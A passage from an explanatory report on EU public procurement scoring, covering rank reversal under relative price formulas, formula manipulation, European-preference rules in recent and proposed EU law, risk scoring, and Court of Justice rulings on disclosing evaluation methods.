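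Lunander studied 90 Swedish tenders, 82 of which scored a single price. In 46 of those 82, the winner would have changed if the lowest price had been lower by some amount. Removing the lowest bid would have changed the winner in only one. Stilger and colleagues removed one bid at a time from 315 tenders. Under the lowest-price formula, removing a losing bid changed the winner in 0.07 per cent of cases. That figure must be a share of all possible removals, since one tender out of 315 would be 0.3 per cent.

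| Study | What the researchers changed | How often the winner changed |
|---|---|---|
| Schotanus and colleagues | Added a losing bid at whatever price would work, no quality threshold | 19 per cent of 100 tenders |
| Schotanus and colleagues | The same, with a quality threshold | 8 per cent of 111 tenders |
| Schotanus and colleagues | Removed the lowest-priced bid, curved formula | About 2.5 per cent |
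| Lunander | Lowered the lowest price as far as necessary | 56 per cent of 82 tenders |
| Lunander | Removed the lowest-priced bid | 1 tender in 82 |
| Stilger and colleagues | Removed one losing bid, lowest-price formula | 0.07 per cent of removals |

Most of the difference comes from whether the researchers added a fictional bid or removed the lowest one. A fictional bid can have any price, but removing the lowest bid only raises the lowest price to the next bidder's. In 60 per cent of the Dutch tenders, the second-lowest price was at most 20 per cent above the lowest, so removing the lowest bid rarely changed the other bids' marks by much.

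Lunander concluded that the risk was small in most tenders, although he found a shift price more often than the Dutch researchers found a possible reversal. One reason is that he left out tenders in which the winner had both the lowest price and the best quality, where no reversal is possible. Schotanus and colleagues kept 75 such tenders among their 211. They also required their fictional bid to lose, which Lunander did not. But the two studies disagree mainly about which possible reversals to count. In Lunander's tenders the lowest price would have had to fall by 55 per cent on average to change the winner, and he considered that unlikely. The fictional Dutch bids were on average 42 per cent below the real lowest price, but Schotanus and colleagues counted them all because they consider it a problem that a losing bid can change the winner at all.

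Averages also hide some close results. In the Swedish IT tender, the lowest price was 655 kronor an hour. If it had been 625 kronor, less than 5 per cent lower, the two leading firms would have swapped places.

The Dutch researchers then simulated 10,000 tenders for each setting to find out what raises the risk. Reversals after a removal were most common, at nearly 4 per cent, when price had a weight of 50 to 70 per cent. They rose from 2.1 per cent with three bids to 4.8 per cent with eight, and almost disappeared when prices varied by only 5 per cent around their average. Schotanus and colleagues say their overall rate agrees with the range of 1.27 to 6.35 per cent in Stilger's study, but that range covers a different event, in which the winner drops out and the runner-up does not take its place, as happened in the Dutch court case.

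If bidders are honest and none drops out, the risk appears small, judging by the removal figures. The 19 per cent figure is more relevant to collusion, but it overstates the danger because a conspirator does not know the other bids in advance. Most buyers would also ask for an explanation of a bid 42 per cent below the rest. But their decision to accept or reject that bid would then determine which of two other firms wins. In Bowsher's example, B's best hope of keeping the contract would be to argue that D's price is abnormally low.

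### The same flaw in the analytic hierarchy process

Rank reversal was the subject of a long dispute over the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a decision method developed by Thomas Saaty. People compare the options in pairs on each criterion, judging, for example, that one is three times as good as another. The method turns these judgements into shares that add up to 1, multiplies the shares by the weights and adds the results for each option.

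Suppose comfort and reliability count equally. Bus Y is four times as comfortable as bus X, and X is three times as reliable as Y. On comfort, X gets a share of 0.20 and Y gets 0.80. On reliability, X gets 0.75 and Y gets 0.25. Y wins by 0.525 to 0.475. Now a third firm offers bus Z, a copy of Y. The comfort shares become 0.11 for X and 0.44 each for Y and Z, and the reliability shares become 0.60 for X and 0.20 each for Y and Z. X now wins with 0.356, against 0.322 each for Y and Z.

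The copy adds no information about X or Y, but it changes the winner because it dilutes the shares on comfort, where Y was strong, more than those on reliability. The decision analysts Belton and Gear criticised AHP on these grounds in 1983. Saaty and a colleague, Vargas, replied the next year, defending rank reversal as legitimate. Copies can matter to some choices, since a hat may lose its appeal once everyone has one. But that defence doesn't apply to a city that wants reliable buses, which are just as useful if another firm sells the same model. Schotanus and colleagues report that Saaty later argued that reversals are not a serious problem if they are only occasional. The frequency studies are therefore relevant to AHP as well, although none of them tested it.

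### Bidding against the formula

*The Effects of Full Transparency in Supplier Selection*, by Telgen and Schotanus, compares four price formulas in a tender where price has a weight of 40 per cent and delivery time 60. The first supplier charges 4,200 euros and delivers in 18 weeks, the second charges 4,500 and needs 15, and the third charges 4,750 and needs 13. Each supplier wins under at least one formula. A bidder that understands a relative formula can also exploit it. Under a linear formula based on the lowest price, the second supplier wins. But if the first supplier persuades a friendly firm to bid less than 3,500 euros with a very long delivery time, the friendly firm loses and the first supplier wins.

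The helper takes some risk with a low bid, because it has to honour the price if it wins by accident. If the formula scores prices on a linear scale from the lowest to the highest bid, the helper can ask for far too much instead. The Swedish energy markets inspectorate used such a formula in 2008 to buy communications advice and chose a firm that charged 1,190 kronor an hour. Lunander shows that if one of the other bidders had asked for 8,300 kronor, the contract would have gone to the firm with the best quality mark, which charged 1,450. Under this formula, the bid with the best quality wins if the highest price is high enough. Buyers have rules for suspiciously low prices, but Stilger and colleagues note that buyers have little experience with suspiciously high ones.

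A bidder can exploit the formula without an accomplice if the buyer scores several prices separately. In one of Denfield's examples, a council expects to buy equal numbers of two items and gives each item's price 25 per cent of the total weight. One firm offers the first item for nothing and the second for 20 pounds. Another charges 10 pounds for each. Both bids would cost the council the same, but the first firm gets 37.5 points and the second gets 25. The formula divides the lowest price by each firm's price, so when one firm bids zero for an item, every firm that charges for it gets no points. A third firm that charges 100 pounds for the first item and 10 for the second also gets 25.

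A firm with a large lead on quality can also exploit the formula by charging a very high price. Stilger and colleagues set the weight of quality at 80 per cent and multiplied each winner's price by fifty. Under the lowest-price formula, the original winner still won in about 10 per cent of tenders. A high price can lower a bidder's score by at most the 20 points available for price, so a lead of more than 20 points on quality is enough to win at any price.

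Honest bidders also have trouble when their price mark depends on the lowest bid. Lunander describes a firm that can offer either a basic service for 150 or a better one for 300, with quality marks of 4 and 5 out of 5. If price has a weight of 40 per cent, the better service scores higher when the lowest bid is below 90, and the basic one scores higher when it is above 90. The firm therefore has to guess a competitor's price to know which of its own offers would score higher. Under absolute scoring it could calculate its price mark in advance, although it would still have to guess its quality mark. Telgen and Schotanus expect this to produce better bids. They cite a study of the Italian finance ministry's IT purchases that found better value for money under absolute scoring, though it covers only one ministry and one type of purchase.

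### The case for putting a price on quality

Bergman and Lundberg (2011) argue against turning prices into marks. They say the method makes it hard for buyers to express their preferences accurately, leaves room for manipulation and treats price in an unreasonably non-linear way. Stilger and colleagues illustrate the last point with a tender for copiers in which price has a weight of 70 per cent and three optional features have 10 per cent each. Under the lowest-price formula, a bid of 180,000 euros with no features ties with one of 210,000 with one feature, 252,000 with two and 315,000 with all three. The first feature is therefore worth 30,000 euros, the second 42,000 and the third 63,000, although their weights are identical.

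Bergman and Lundberg's alternative is to subtract the value of quality from the price:

evaluation price = P − b × Q

Here P is the bid price, Q is the quality mark and b is the amount the buyer will pay for one more mark. The bid with the lowest evaluation price wins. A bid's evaluation price does not depend on the other bids, so adding or removing a bid cannot reverse the order of the rest.

Bergman and Lundberg concede in *Sourcing for Government Goods and Services* that their preference rests on practical considerations, since in principle a buyer can turn price into quality or quality into price and get the same result. One practical advantage is that the buyer can easily lower the value of an extra mark as quality rises. Suppose the city pays 100,000 euros for each of the first 60 non-price marks and 40,000 for each one after that. The evaluation prices are 5.40 million for A, 5.28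 million for B and 7.36 million for C. B still wins, but its lead over A falls from 1.2 million to 0.12 million.

They don't recommend the method for every purchase. If the buyer knows what quality costs, it can set a minimum standard and take the lowest price. If it can't check quality after delivery, they think it may do better with a vaguer quality scale, because it can then give low marks to firms it expects to cut corners. That would make the scoring less predictable for everyone else. In their sample of 651 Swedish procurements from 2007 and 2008, buyers turned price into marks in 51 per cent, turned quality into money in 10 per cent, and took the lowest price in 38 per cent.

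### Why buyers keep relative scoring

The most practical reason is that a buyer may not know what the market will charge. Ten of the 14 absolute formulas in Stilger's collection need an extra input, such as a reference price or a price range. If the city sets its scale from 8 to 16 million euros and all the bids are above 16 million, every bidder gets 0 for price. Denfield also warns that a published maximum price may encourage bidders to aim for it, and advises buyers not to guess when they have no idea what price is reasonable.

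The city needs only a rough idea of the market price to set a linear scale. As long as every bid falls inside the scale, only its width affects the differences between the bids' price scores. A scale from 9 to 17 million would separate the three buses as much as one from 8 to 16 million. The city can therefore set the ends generously, provided that it raises the weight of price as it widens the scale. Bergman and Lundberg's formula requires no market price, only a view of what quality is worth.

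A fixed lower end may conflict with Swedish law, however. The lawyers Brunlid and Larsson report a ruling by the country's Supreme Administrative Court that a buyer may not use a model that gives no credit for bidding below a certain price. On the city's scale, bids of 7 million and 8 million would both get 100 marks. Denfield's version avoids this by giving full marks only at a price of zero.

Relative scoring also uses the full scale, because the lowest bid always gets 100 marks and, under the linear formula, the highest gets 0. Price therefore keeps its published weight however close the bids are, but tiny price differences can then decide the award, as they did with Monat's three cars. One of Stilger's real tenders had two bids, at 1.97 and 2.05 euros, with quality marks of 29 and 75. Under the lowest-price formula, the cheaper bid wins only if price has a weight of more than 92 per cent.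 Under the linear formula, 32 per cent is enough, although the cheaper bid saves 4 per cent and has less than half the quality marks.

As a compromise, Denfield suggests giving 0 marks at twice the median price. In the bus example the median is 12 million whether C asks for 14 or 18 million, so raising C's price no longer changes whether A or B wins. A bid that moves the median would still change the marks, but an extreme bid would no longer have an outsized effect.

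Denfield observes that some authorities would also rather let the market decide what a public service is worth than state it themselves. Under a fixed scale, anyone can work out in advance how many pounds a quality mark is worth. A relative formula still puts a price on the service, but nobody knows it until the bids arrive.

Portugal prohibits relative scoring in public procurement, while South Africa requires a relative price formula when buyers award contracts on several criteria. Schotanus and colleagues would allow relative scoring only in exceptional cases, such as when price has a very low or very high weight and the buyer knows little about market prices. HIS, the Dutch government buying office that supplied 252 of the 303 tenders in their study, previously used relative scoring for most of its contracts. After seeing the results, it started a programme to change its methods and now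 uses relative scoring only in exceptional cases.

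## How do local content and risk enter the score?

Price enters the score through a formula, but a buyer can favour local production or a safe supplier without giving marks for either. It can refuse certain bids, adjust prices before comparing them, or write a condition into the contract, and this choice can cost as much as any scoring weight.

### Four ways to favour domestic supply

The strictest method is to exclude firms from outside the favoured territory. A milder rule admits every firm but requires a minimum share of each bid's value to come from the territory. With a price advantage, the buyer adds a percentage to foreign prices when comparing bids, but pays the winner the price it bid. The buyer can also award points for local content, as the city in the bus example does.

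US federal agencies use the price advantage. Under the Buy American rules, a civilian agency adds 20 per cent to a foreign bid if the cheapest domestic bidder is a large company, and 30 per cent if it is a small one. The Department of Defense adds 50 per cent.

For the buses, suppose the local content mark equals the local share of the bid's value, which is 20 per cent for A, 40 for B and 90 for C. A's manufacturer is the only foreign firm, and any bid with a local share of at least half gets the price advantage. The middle column of the table shows a tender with weights of 50 for price, 30 for quality and 10 for risk. Only the last two rows include a criterion for local content.

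| Method | Winner and price with quality and risk scored | Winner and price on price alone |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | B, 12 million | A, 10 million |
| Exclude A's manufacturer | B, 12 million | B, 12 million |
| Minimum local share of 50 per cent | C, 14 million | C, 14 million |
| Price advantage of 20 per cent | B, 12 million | A, 10 million |
| Price advantage of 50 per cent | C, 14 million | C, 14 million |
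| Points for local content, weight 10 | B, 12 million | – |
| Points for local content, weight 22, with quality cut to 18 | C, 14 million | – |

Excluding A's manufacturer makes no difference if the city scores quality, because B wins anyway, but it costs the city 2 million euros if it buys on price alone. The minimum share risks a higher price because it removes both A and B. If C had guessed that it would be the only bidder left, it would have had little reason to bid as low as 14 million.

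When price is the only criterion, a price advantage of 20 per cent means the city never pays more than 20 per cent above the cheapest foreign bid. Points for local content have no such limit. With a weight of 10, C gets five more points than B for local content. To gain five points on price instead, C would have to cut its bid from 14 million to about 12.3 million euros. The five points are therefore in effect worth about 1.7 million euros to C, although the city never states that amount.

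If C wins, the city pays 2 million more than it would for B, and the local value of the contract rises from 4.8 million to 12.6 million. Each extra euro of local production therefore costs the city about 26 cents, not counting C's lower marks for quality and risk.

### Who counts as domestic in the EU

A Finnish city cannot use any of these methods to favour Finnish buses over Polish ones. The EU treaties guarantee the free movement of goods and services between member states, and Article 18 of the procurement directive requires buyers to treat bidders equally. In the *Du Pont de Nemours Italiana* case (1990), the European Court of Justice struck down an Italian rule that reserved 30 per cent of certain public purchases for suppliers in the south of the country, even though the rule also hurt firms in northern Italy. Three years later Denmark lost a case over the Storebælt bridge because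 the tender required the builder to use as many Danish materials and workers as possible.

If all 27 EU countries favoured domestic content, the single market would stop working for public contracts. Solaris, a Polish bus manufacturer, could sell to Polish cities and hardly anywhere else. An EU buyer that favours local content therefore has to treat at least the whole Union as local.

International agreements extend equal treatment to some bidders from outside the EU. The most important is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA), whose members include the United States, Japan and South Korea. A bidder is "covered" if such an agreement gives it a right to take part, and a buyer must treat covered bidders as well as European ones. The Austrian Ministry of Justice's *Table of EU Files with Public Procurement Provisions* (2026) explains that nobody can draw up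 one list of covered countries because each agreement applies only to certain authorities and purchases. A Korean firm may therefore have rights in one city's tender but not in another's.

China and Turkey have no such agreement with the EU. This matters for buses because Chinese manufacturers have quickly gained market share in Europe with low prices.

### Kolin and Qingdao

Kolin, a Turkish construction firm, lost a Croatian railway contract and complained that the buyer had let the winner add evidence of its past work after the deadline. In October 2024 the European Court of Justice held that Kolin could not rely on the EU directive, because no agreement gave Turkish firms equal access to EU public contracts. Under the ruling, a buyer can decide whether to admit such a firm and, if it does, can adjust the result of the comparison between bids to reflect the firm's different legal position.

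In the second case, a consortium led by the Chinese train manufacturer CRRC Qingdao Sifang bid for a Romanian contract for electric trains. The railway authority applied a Romanian emergency law that excluded bidders from countries without an agreement. In March 2025 the court ruled that Romania had no power to make that law, because only the EU can set trade policy towards non-EU countries. The consortium still had no right to equal treatment. Individual buyers may therefore exclude Chinese bidders, but national law may not require them to.

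The Commission then published answers to buyers' questions about the rulings. In *Bordering the irresponsible*, Sanchez-Graells criticises one answer, which lets a buyer that published no rule on uncovered bidders accept or reject one "at any moment during the procurement process". A Chinese manufacturer could spend months preparing a bid for the city's buses, come first on points, and only then learn that the city would reject it. The Commission's answers also state that uncovered firms cannot invoke EU requirements of transparency and proportionality, so they have only the protections of national law, if any.

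An older rule for utilities, including public transport operators, gives local content only a weak preference. These buyers may reject a supply bid if more than half of its value comes from uncovered countries. If they don't reject it, they must prefer a bid with less foreign content only when the two prices are within 3 per cent of each other. At 14 million euros, C would get that preference only against a rival bidding about 13.6 million or more.

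### Percentages fixed in EU law

Under the International Procurement Instrument, a 2022 EU regulation, the Commission can order buyers to exclude a country's bidders or reduce their scores if it finds that the country shuts EU firms out of its public contracts. These orders can cover building works worth at least 15 million euros and goods and services worth at least 5 million. The reduction can be up to 50 per cent of a bid's total score. If price is the only criterion, the buyer instead raises the bid price by up to 100 per cent when comparing bids.

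If such an order applied to B's manufacturer, a reduction of 9 per cent would be enough to give C the contract, because B leads by 80.7 points to 73.7. At the maximum reduction of 50 per cent, a bid can score no more than 50 points, so it loses to any unaffected bid with more than 50. In most tenders this amounts to exclusion. The rule for price-only tenders is less severe, because a bid can still win if it costs less than half as much as the cheapest unaffected one.

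The Net-Zero Industry Act, a 2024 EU regulation on technologies such as solar panels and batteries, mainly uses contract conditions. These apply when one non-EU country supplies more than half of the EU's demand for a technology or its main components. The winning bidder may then source no more than half of the technology's value from that country, and must pay a charge of at least 10 per cent of that value if it breaks the condition. Buyers may drop the condition if it would raise costs disproportionately, which they may presume when the increase exceeds 20 per cent.

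That limit still leaves room for judgement. C's buses cost 17 per cent more than B's but 40 per cent more than A's, so if the rule applied to buses, the city could keep or drop the condition depending on which bid it compared with C's.

Governments can also award points for resilience when they auction support for renewable energy. If they do, the Act requires them to give sustainability and resilience a weight of at least 5 per cent each, and the non-price criteria a combined weight of 15 to 30 per cent.

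The Industrial Accelerator Act, which the Commission proposed in March 2026, would return to minimum shares. Loyens & Loeff, a Benelux law firm, sets out the thresholds in its article *The EU Industrial Accelerator Act* (2026). From 2029, buyers would have to reject bids for buildings, infrastructure and motor vehicles unless at least 25 per cent of the aluminium was both low-carbon and from the EU. The same rule would apply to 5 per cent of the concrete and mortar in buildings and infrastructure. A quarter of the steel would have to be low-carbon but could come from anywhere. Certain electric vehicles would need EU assembly and EU-made components, batteries and electronics.

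According to the Austrian ministry, the Commission left out an origin rule for steel because it had already proposed separate trade measures against global overcapacity. When member states discussed the text in April, some still wanted an origin rule, and many objected to the Commission's power to decide which countries count as part of the scheme. Buyers could depart from the thresholds if only one firm could supply the product, if no suitable bid arrived, or if the cost was disproportionate. Bidders would prove their percentages with a self-declaration. Loyens & Loeff expect buyers to ask for more evidence, because the proposal doesn't set out the consequences of a false declaration.

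### European preference in the September 2026 proposal

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the three main procurement directives. It contains all four methods in the bus table. According to Loyens & Loeff, a buyer could limit a tender to EU and covered firms, require a minimum share of EU or covered content, or give such bids an advantage on price or in the scoring. Kroet and Pandiello (2026) note in *EU’s procurement overhaul sets framework for ‘European preference’* that the regulation itself would impose no general duty to buy European, but would supply common rules for sector laws that do. The Commission could also close particular tenders to uncovered bidders.

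Accounts of the minimum share differ on whether value from outside Europe can count towards it. magyarbusz.info's *New public procurement reform could provide a protective umbrella* (2026), an article on a Hungarian bus industry site, describes a power to exclude bids with less than 50 per cent of their value from Europe. In McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* (2026), an Irish law firm's briefing on a draft that leaked in July, value from covered countries also counts towards the 50 per cent. The second reading is more plausible for the adopted text too, because Loyens & Loeff describe content requirements that count covered goods. A Korean battery could then help a bus to reach the threshold, but a Chinese one could not. McCann FitzGerald doubt that buyers can easily verify such shares in a long supply chain.

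In a simpler example from Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's vice-president for industry, a municipality could turn away a Chinese company, or a European company offering a Chinese product, if European firms lack adequate access to China's public contracts.

The July draft let buyers treat European preference as part of quality, and the adopted proposal does too. The Commission's press release, which Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026) reproduces, lists European preference as a quality consideration alongside environmental, social and security ones. According to the release, buyers have "full discretion over which quality criteria to apply and in which proportion". A buyer could apparently use points for origin to meet most or all of the proposal's minimum weight for quality, which is generally 30 per cent.

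In the bus example, with weights of 70 for price and 30 for local content, C wins with 77.0 points, A gets 76.0 and B gets 70.3. The city would meet the requirement to consider quality without scoring any bus on quality, and it would buy the most expensive bus and rank the best one last. Under the July draft's explanatory memorandum, quality criteria must relate to the subject matter of the contract, which might prevent this. But the proposal treats origin as a legitimate criterion, so that objection would probably fail.

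An alliance of campaign groups and trade unions has criticised the same feature. The Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *NGOs, trade unions, social economy organisations and progressive businesses welcome progress* (2026) points out that, under Article 98, origin shares one part of the score with staff qualifications, environmental benefits and social conditions, so giving more weight to one leaves less for the others.

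The European Parliament and the Council of member states can still change all of this. The rules would not apply until two years after the regulation enters into force.

### What preference buys and what it costs

Supporters of European preference want to keep factories and suppliers that Europe might need in a crisis. In June 2026 the heads of four bus manufacturers, Beulas, Hess, Solaris and VDL, asked for European content requirements in publicly funded bus purchases. Ara's *European preference* reports that Séjourné defended the proposal by asking how else to stop car manufacturing from disappearing in Germany. More than 80 per cent of respondents to the Commission's consultation supported priority for European goods in strategic sectors, although they were not a random sample.

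The resilience argument is stronger for the EU as a whole than for the city that pays. If C wins, the city spends an extra 2 million euros, but a surviving European bus industry benefits every other buyer too. A city that looks after its own budget will therefore spend too little on resilience, and one that does choose local content may have other motives, such as a factory nearby. This is a reason to set local content rules at EU level, and perhaps to fund them there. The same applies to reciprocity, since one city refusing Chinese buses is unlikely to make China open its market, but the whole EU refusing them might.

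Hufbauer and Jung, at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, estimated in 2020 that American preference rules cost taxpayers more than 250,000 dollars a year for each job saved. *The Increasing Cost of Buying American* (Bombardini and colleagues, 2024) gave a lower estimate of roughly 110,000 to 140,000 dollars per job for the existing rules on finished goods, but expected planned increases in the required domestic content to cost 150,000 to 240,000 dollars per job. Neither estimate transfers directly to Europe, but the rising cost is a reason for caution about minimum shares, because a manufacturer replaces the easiest foreign parts first and each further step is more expensive.

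In June 2025 the European Commission used the International Procurement Instrument for the first time, excluding Chinese firms from EU medical device contracts worth more than 5 million euros. Within weeks China retaliated by excluding European firms from its own larger medical device contracts, but it exempted those that manufacture in China.

Preference also reduces the number of bids, which is already low. The European Court of Auditors found that the average number of bidders per procedure fell from 5.7 in 2011 to 3.2 in 2021. The Hungarian bus site, which is sympathetic to the manufacturers, warns that if they use the protection only to shelter from competition, they could face less pressure to cut costs and develop products faster.

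The Commission has not shown that the benefits exceed these costs. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected the first version in April 2026 and asked the Commission to provide evidence for the "Buy European" measure and assess its economic effects. The board approved a revised version in June, with reservations. The budget section of the Commission's July draft estimates that the new quality rules would cost bidders 233 million euros a year in paperwork and public buyers 92 million, but it does not estimate how much more buyers would pay for European products.

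### What a risk mark measures

In the bus example, B has a risk mark of 80 and C has 50, but the marks could refer to several kinds of risk. The city might worry that the manufacturer will deliver late or go bankrupt. It might worry about depending on parts from one country, which could stop exporting them. It might also worry about security, or that the price is too low for the firm to keep its promises.

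In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and found that the firm could remotely access its battery and power controls. In theory, the manufacturer could stop the bus. If a delivery is late, the city can rent vehicles, but a fleet that a foreign firm can switch off is a much more serious problem. A single risk score averages the two, so a punctual manufacturer with remote access to its buses could get the same 60 as a late one without it.

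### Probability times loss

For risks with a financial cost, the standard measure is the expected loss:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₖLₖ

Here each p is the probability that something goes wrong and L is the loss if it does. If late delivery would cost the city 1.5 million euros, and the probability is 20 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B, the expected losses are 300,000 and 75,000 euros, a difference of 225,000. B gets two more points than A for risk, which would offset a price increase of about 600,000 euros. The weight of 10 therefore penalises A's risk nearly three times as heavily as the expected loss would justify. The city could avoid this by adding each bid's expected loss to its price and dropping the risk criterion.

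Expected loss is hard to estimate, because few buyers have the data to know whether a probability is 5 or 10 per cent. It is also the same, 300,000 euros, for a 1 per cent chance of losing 30 million euros and a 20 per cent chance of losing 1.5 million, although only the larger loss could ruin a small town. Such a town can reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid that risk.

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead, rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. These scales are ordinal: a 4 is more than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much, so the product has no clear meaning. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating, and that typical matrices can reliably rank fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. A matrix can do worse than random choice when severe events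 are rare and mild ones common. Supplier risks typically follow this pattern, because short delays are common and bankruptcies are rare.

Suppose each likelihood level covers 20 percentage points and each impact level covers 1 million euros.

| Bidder | Probability | Loss (million euros) | Levels | Matrix score | Expected loss (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 39% | 1.9 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 0.74 |
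| Y | 21% | 2.1 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 0.44 |

Bidder Y looks 50 per cent riskier than bidder X on the matrix, but its expected loss is 40 per cent lower. If the city converts the risk scores into marks, with 25 as the worst score and 0 as the best, X gets 84 and Y gets 76. At a weight of 10 and a price of about 12 million euros, the matrix gives X, the bidder with the higher expected loss, an advantage worth about 230,000 euros.

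A risk matrix can still help staff list what might go wrong, and adding a decimal point to a guessed number doesn't make it more reliable. But multiplying a matrix score by a weight puts a money value on the risk, so the buyer still needs some estimate of probability and loss.

### Counting the same thing twice

Risk overlaps with other criteria more than most criteria do. Suppose the city decides that its main risk is dependence on foreign parts and gives each bus a risk mark equal to its local share. Local content and risk each still have a published weight of 10, but origin now has an effective weight of 20, and C wins with 77.7 points to B's 76.7. Under the proposed regulation this could easily happen by accident, because European preference and resilience both count as quality, and a committee could reward the same European battery under each.

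A low price can cause a similar problem. If the committee thinks A's price is suspiciously low and takes 40 marks off its risk score, A loses 4 points. That cancels nearly half of A's lead over B on price, so the committee has weakened the price formula for one bidder without saying so. The bidder's right to explain a low price already addresses this concern, and if the explanation is convincing, there is no remaining risk to deduct marks for.

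Buyers usually assess a firm's financial strength at the selection stage. In the *Lianakis* judgment (2008), the European Court of Justice ruled that criteria about a bidder's ability to perform the contract cannot be award criteria. The 2014 directive made an exception for the quality of the staff who will do the work, if it significantly affects the result. A bus buyer that marks down a firm for poor finances in the award score therefore has a weak legal case, even if it scores finances only once.

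### Threshold, contract clause or points

A threshold suits harm that no discount could make up for. If the city will not accept a bus that its manufacturer can stop remotely, the specification should rule it out, since under a points system a bidder could offset the lost points with a lower price. Deciding who fails is difficult. The July draft added a ground for excluding firms that are not reliable enough to address security risks, and McCann FitzGerald expect buyers to struggle to apply it consistently because it may rest on a broad risk assessment rather than proven misconduct.

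A contract clause works best when the loss is easy to measure and the supplier can pay. If the city charges for each day a bus is late, a manufacturer with a 20 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1.5 million euros has to add about 300,000 euros to its price or absorb the expected cost. The city no longer needs to estimate the probability, which the manufacturer can judge better because it knows its own factory. The clause is worth little if the firm goes bankrupt. The city can ask for a bank guarantee, but that costs money and may keep small firms from bidding. The charges in the Net-Zero Industry Act are clauses of this type.

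Awarding points for lower risk makes sense when more safety is worth more money, bids differ in how much of it they offer, and no contract clause could recover the loss. Supply dependence fits these conditions better than the other risks do. A second source of batteries reduces the risk, a third reduces it further, and no bus manufacturer could compensate a city for an export ban. If the city scores supply dependence, it should do so only once, as either local content or risk. The two criteria can rank the same bids differently, because a bus with parts from several friendly countries may have a more secure supply than one with every part from a single European factory.

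## What must an EU public buyer disclose about its scoring?

If the city scores local content or supply risk, it must tell bidders and state each criterion's weight. EU law does not require it to disclose its price formula or marking scales in advance, although with the same weights and marks, B won the bus contract under one formula and A won it under another.

### What Article 67 requires

Article 67 of the 2014 public procurement directive requires buyers to choose the "most economically advantageous tender". A buyer may identify that tender by price or cost alone, or by the best price-quality ratio, which adds criteria such as technical merit, environmental effects or delivery time. It may also fix the price and let firms compete on quality only. Member states may forbid their buyers to award contracts on price alone.

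Every criterion must be linked to the subject matter of the contract, meaning the goods, works or services that the buyer is paying for. A criterion can concern the production process, even if that process has no effect on the finished product. The city could therefore give marks for assembling these buses with renewable electricity, but not for the manufacturer's donations to a local hospital.

The criteria must not give the buyer unrestricted freedom of choice. In its guidance on concessions (contracts in which the firm earns its income from running the service), the European Commission rejects criteria that refer to the "satisfaction of the contracting authority". The buyer must also be able to check what bidders promise. If a city gives marks for a vehicle range of 400 kilometres, it needs a way to verify the range and must do so if in doubt.

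Buyers normally publish the weights as figures, but Article 67 also allows a range "with an appropriate maximum spread". If the city announced a price weight of between 50 and 70 per cent, with the other three weights shrinking in proportion as it rose, B would win at 50 and A at 70. The published range would therefore not determine the winner.

If weighting is impossible for objective reasons, the buyer may instead list the criteria in decreasing order of importance, and so disclose even less. Suppose the city lists price, quality, local content and risk, in that order. Weights of 80, 10, 6 and 4 fit that order, as do weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and weights of 30, 28, 26 and 16. A wins under the first set with 88.6 points, B under the second with 76.3, and C under the third with 75.2.

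### Sub-weights that come too late

Buyers often divide a criterion into parts, and bidders have gone to court because a committee set the weight of each part only after the bids had arrived. In *ATI EAC* (2005), which concerned a contract for bus services in the Venice area, the buyer had published a 25-point criterion with five sub-headings, covering support structures such as depots. After the deadline, but before anyone opened the bids, the committee divided the 25 points among the five sub-headings.

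The European Court of Justice accepted that a buyer may divide a criterion's points among sub-criteria after publication, on three conditions that it has repeated since. The division must not change the published criteria, it must not contain anything that could have affected how firms prepared their bids had they known of it, and the buyer must not have adopted it for reasons likely to discriminate against one of them.

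In *Lianakis* (2008), the Greek town of Alexandroupolis was buying a land register and town plan for one district. It published three criteria in order of priority, with the experts' experience first. During the evaluation, the committee gave the criteria weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent. It also decided to measure experience by the value of past projects, with the full 60 points for more than 12 million euros. The court ruled that a buyer may not later set weights and sub-criteria that it had not told the bidders about beforehand.

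Most sub-weights that matter will fail the test if the buyer sets them late, because bidders would have prepared their tenders differently had they known them. If the city gave half of its 30 quality points to accessibility, a manufacturer that knew this might have offered a different floor or door. A buyer that publishes only an order of importance still has to turn that order into numbers, and losing bidders can then argue that knowing the numbers would have changed their bids.

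### The *Dimarso* judgment

In 2012 the Flemish Region sought a firm to survey housing in Flanders, a contract worth an estimated 1.4 million euros. It published two criteria, quality and price, each marked "50/100". Four firms bid. The committee rated each bid's quality as "high", "satisfactory" or "low", a scale the region had not published, and then looked at the prices. Three bids were rated "high" and one "low". Ipsos won with the lowest price of the three, and TNS Dimarso, which came third, sued.

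The Belgian Council of State, which heard the case, recognised that the choice of method, such as the price formula, could decide the result. It asked the European Court of Justice whether buyers must publish their method in advance.

The European Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that public buyers need not disclose the method they use to score bids. However, the method may not change the award criteria or their relative weighting. To prevent favouritism, the buyer must in principle also fix the method before opening the bids. If it can show that this was impossible, it may fix the method after reviewing them.

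The judgment concerned the previous directive, but the law firm Mills & Reeve's note *Is a contracting authority obliged to disclose its evaluation methodology?* (2019) treats the judgment's principles as still relevant because the 2014 directive changed little on this point.

### Does a formula alter the weights?

The court doubted that the Flemish method respected the published weights. A scale that gives three of four bids the same mark cannot show smaller differences in quality between them, and the court thought this could give price "decisive weight" among those bids. It left the Belgian court to check.

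A finer scale would not have settled the matter. The table shows the scores if the region had turned "high" into 100 marks and "low" into 60, and had scored only the price of the basic survey. It applies two common price formulas to the real prices, with each criterion weighted at 50 per cent.

| Bidder | Price (euros) | Quality mark | Total, lowest price over bid price | Total, linear between lowest and highest bid |
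|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 913,570 | 100 | **96.1** | 75.5 |
| Significant GfK | 975,520 | 100 | 93.2 | 54.1 |
| TNS Dimarso | 987,360 | 100 | 92.7 | 50.0 |
| New Information & Data | 842,608 | 60 | 80.0 | **80.0** |

Ipsos wins under the first formula, while New Information & Data, which actually came last, wins under the second. Both formulas multiply the marks by the published 50 per cent, and the region could have chosen either without telling anyone.

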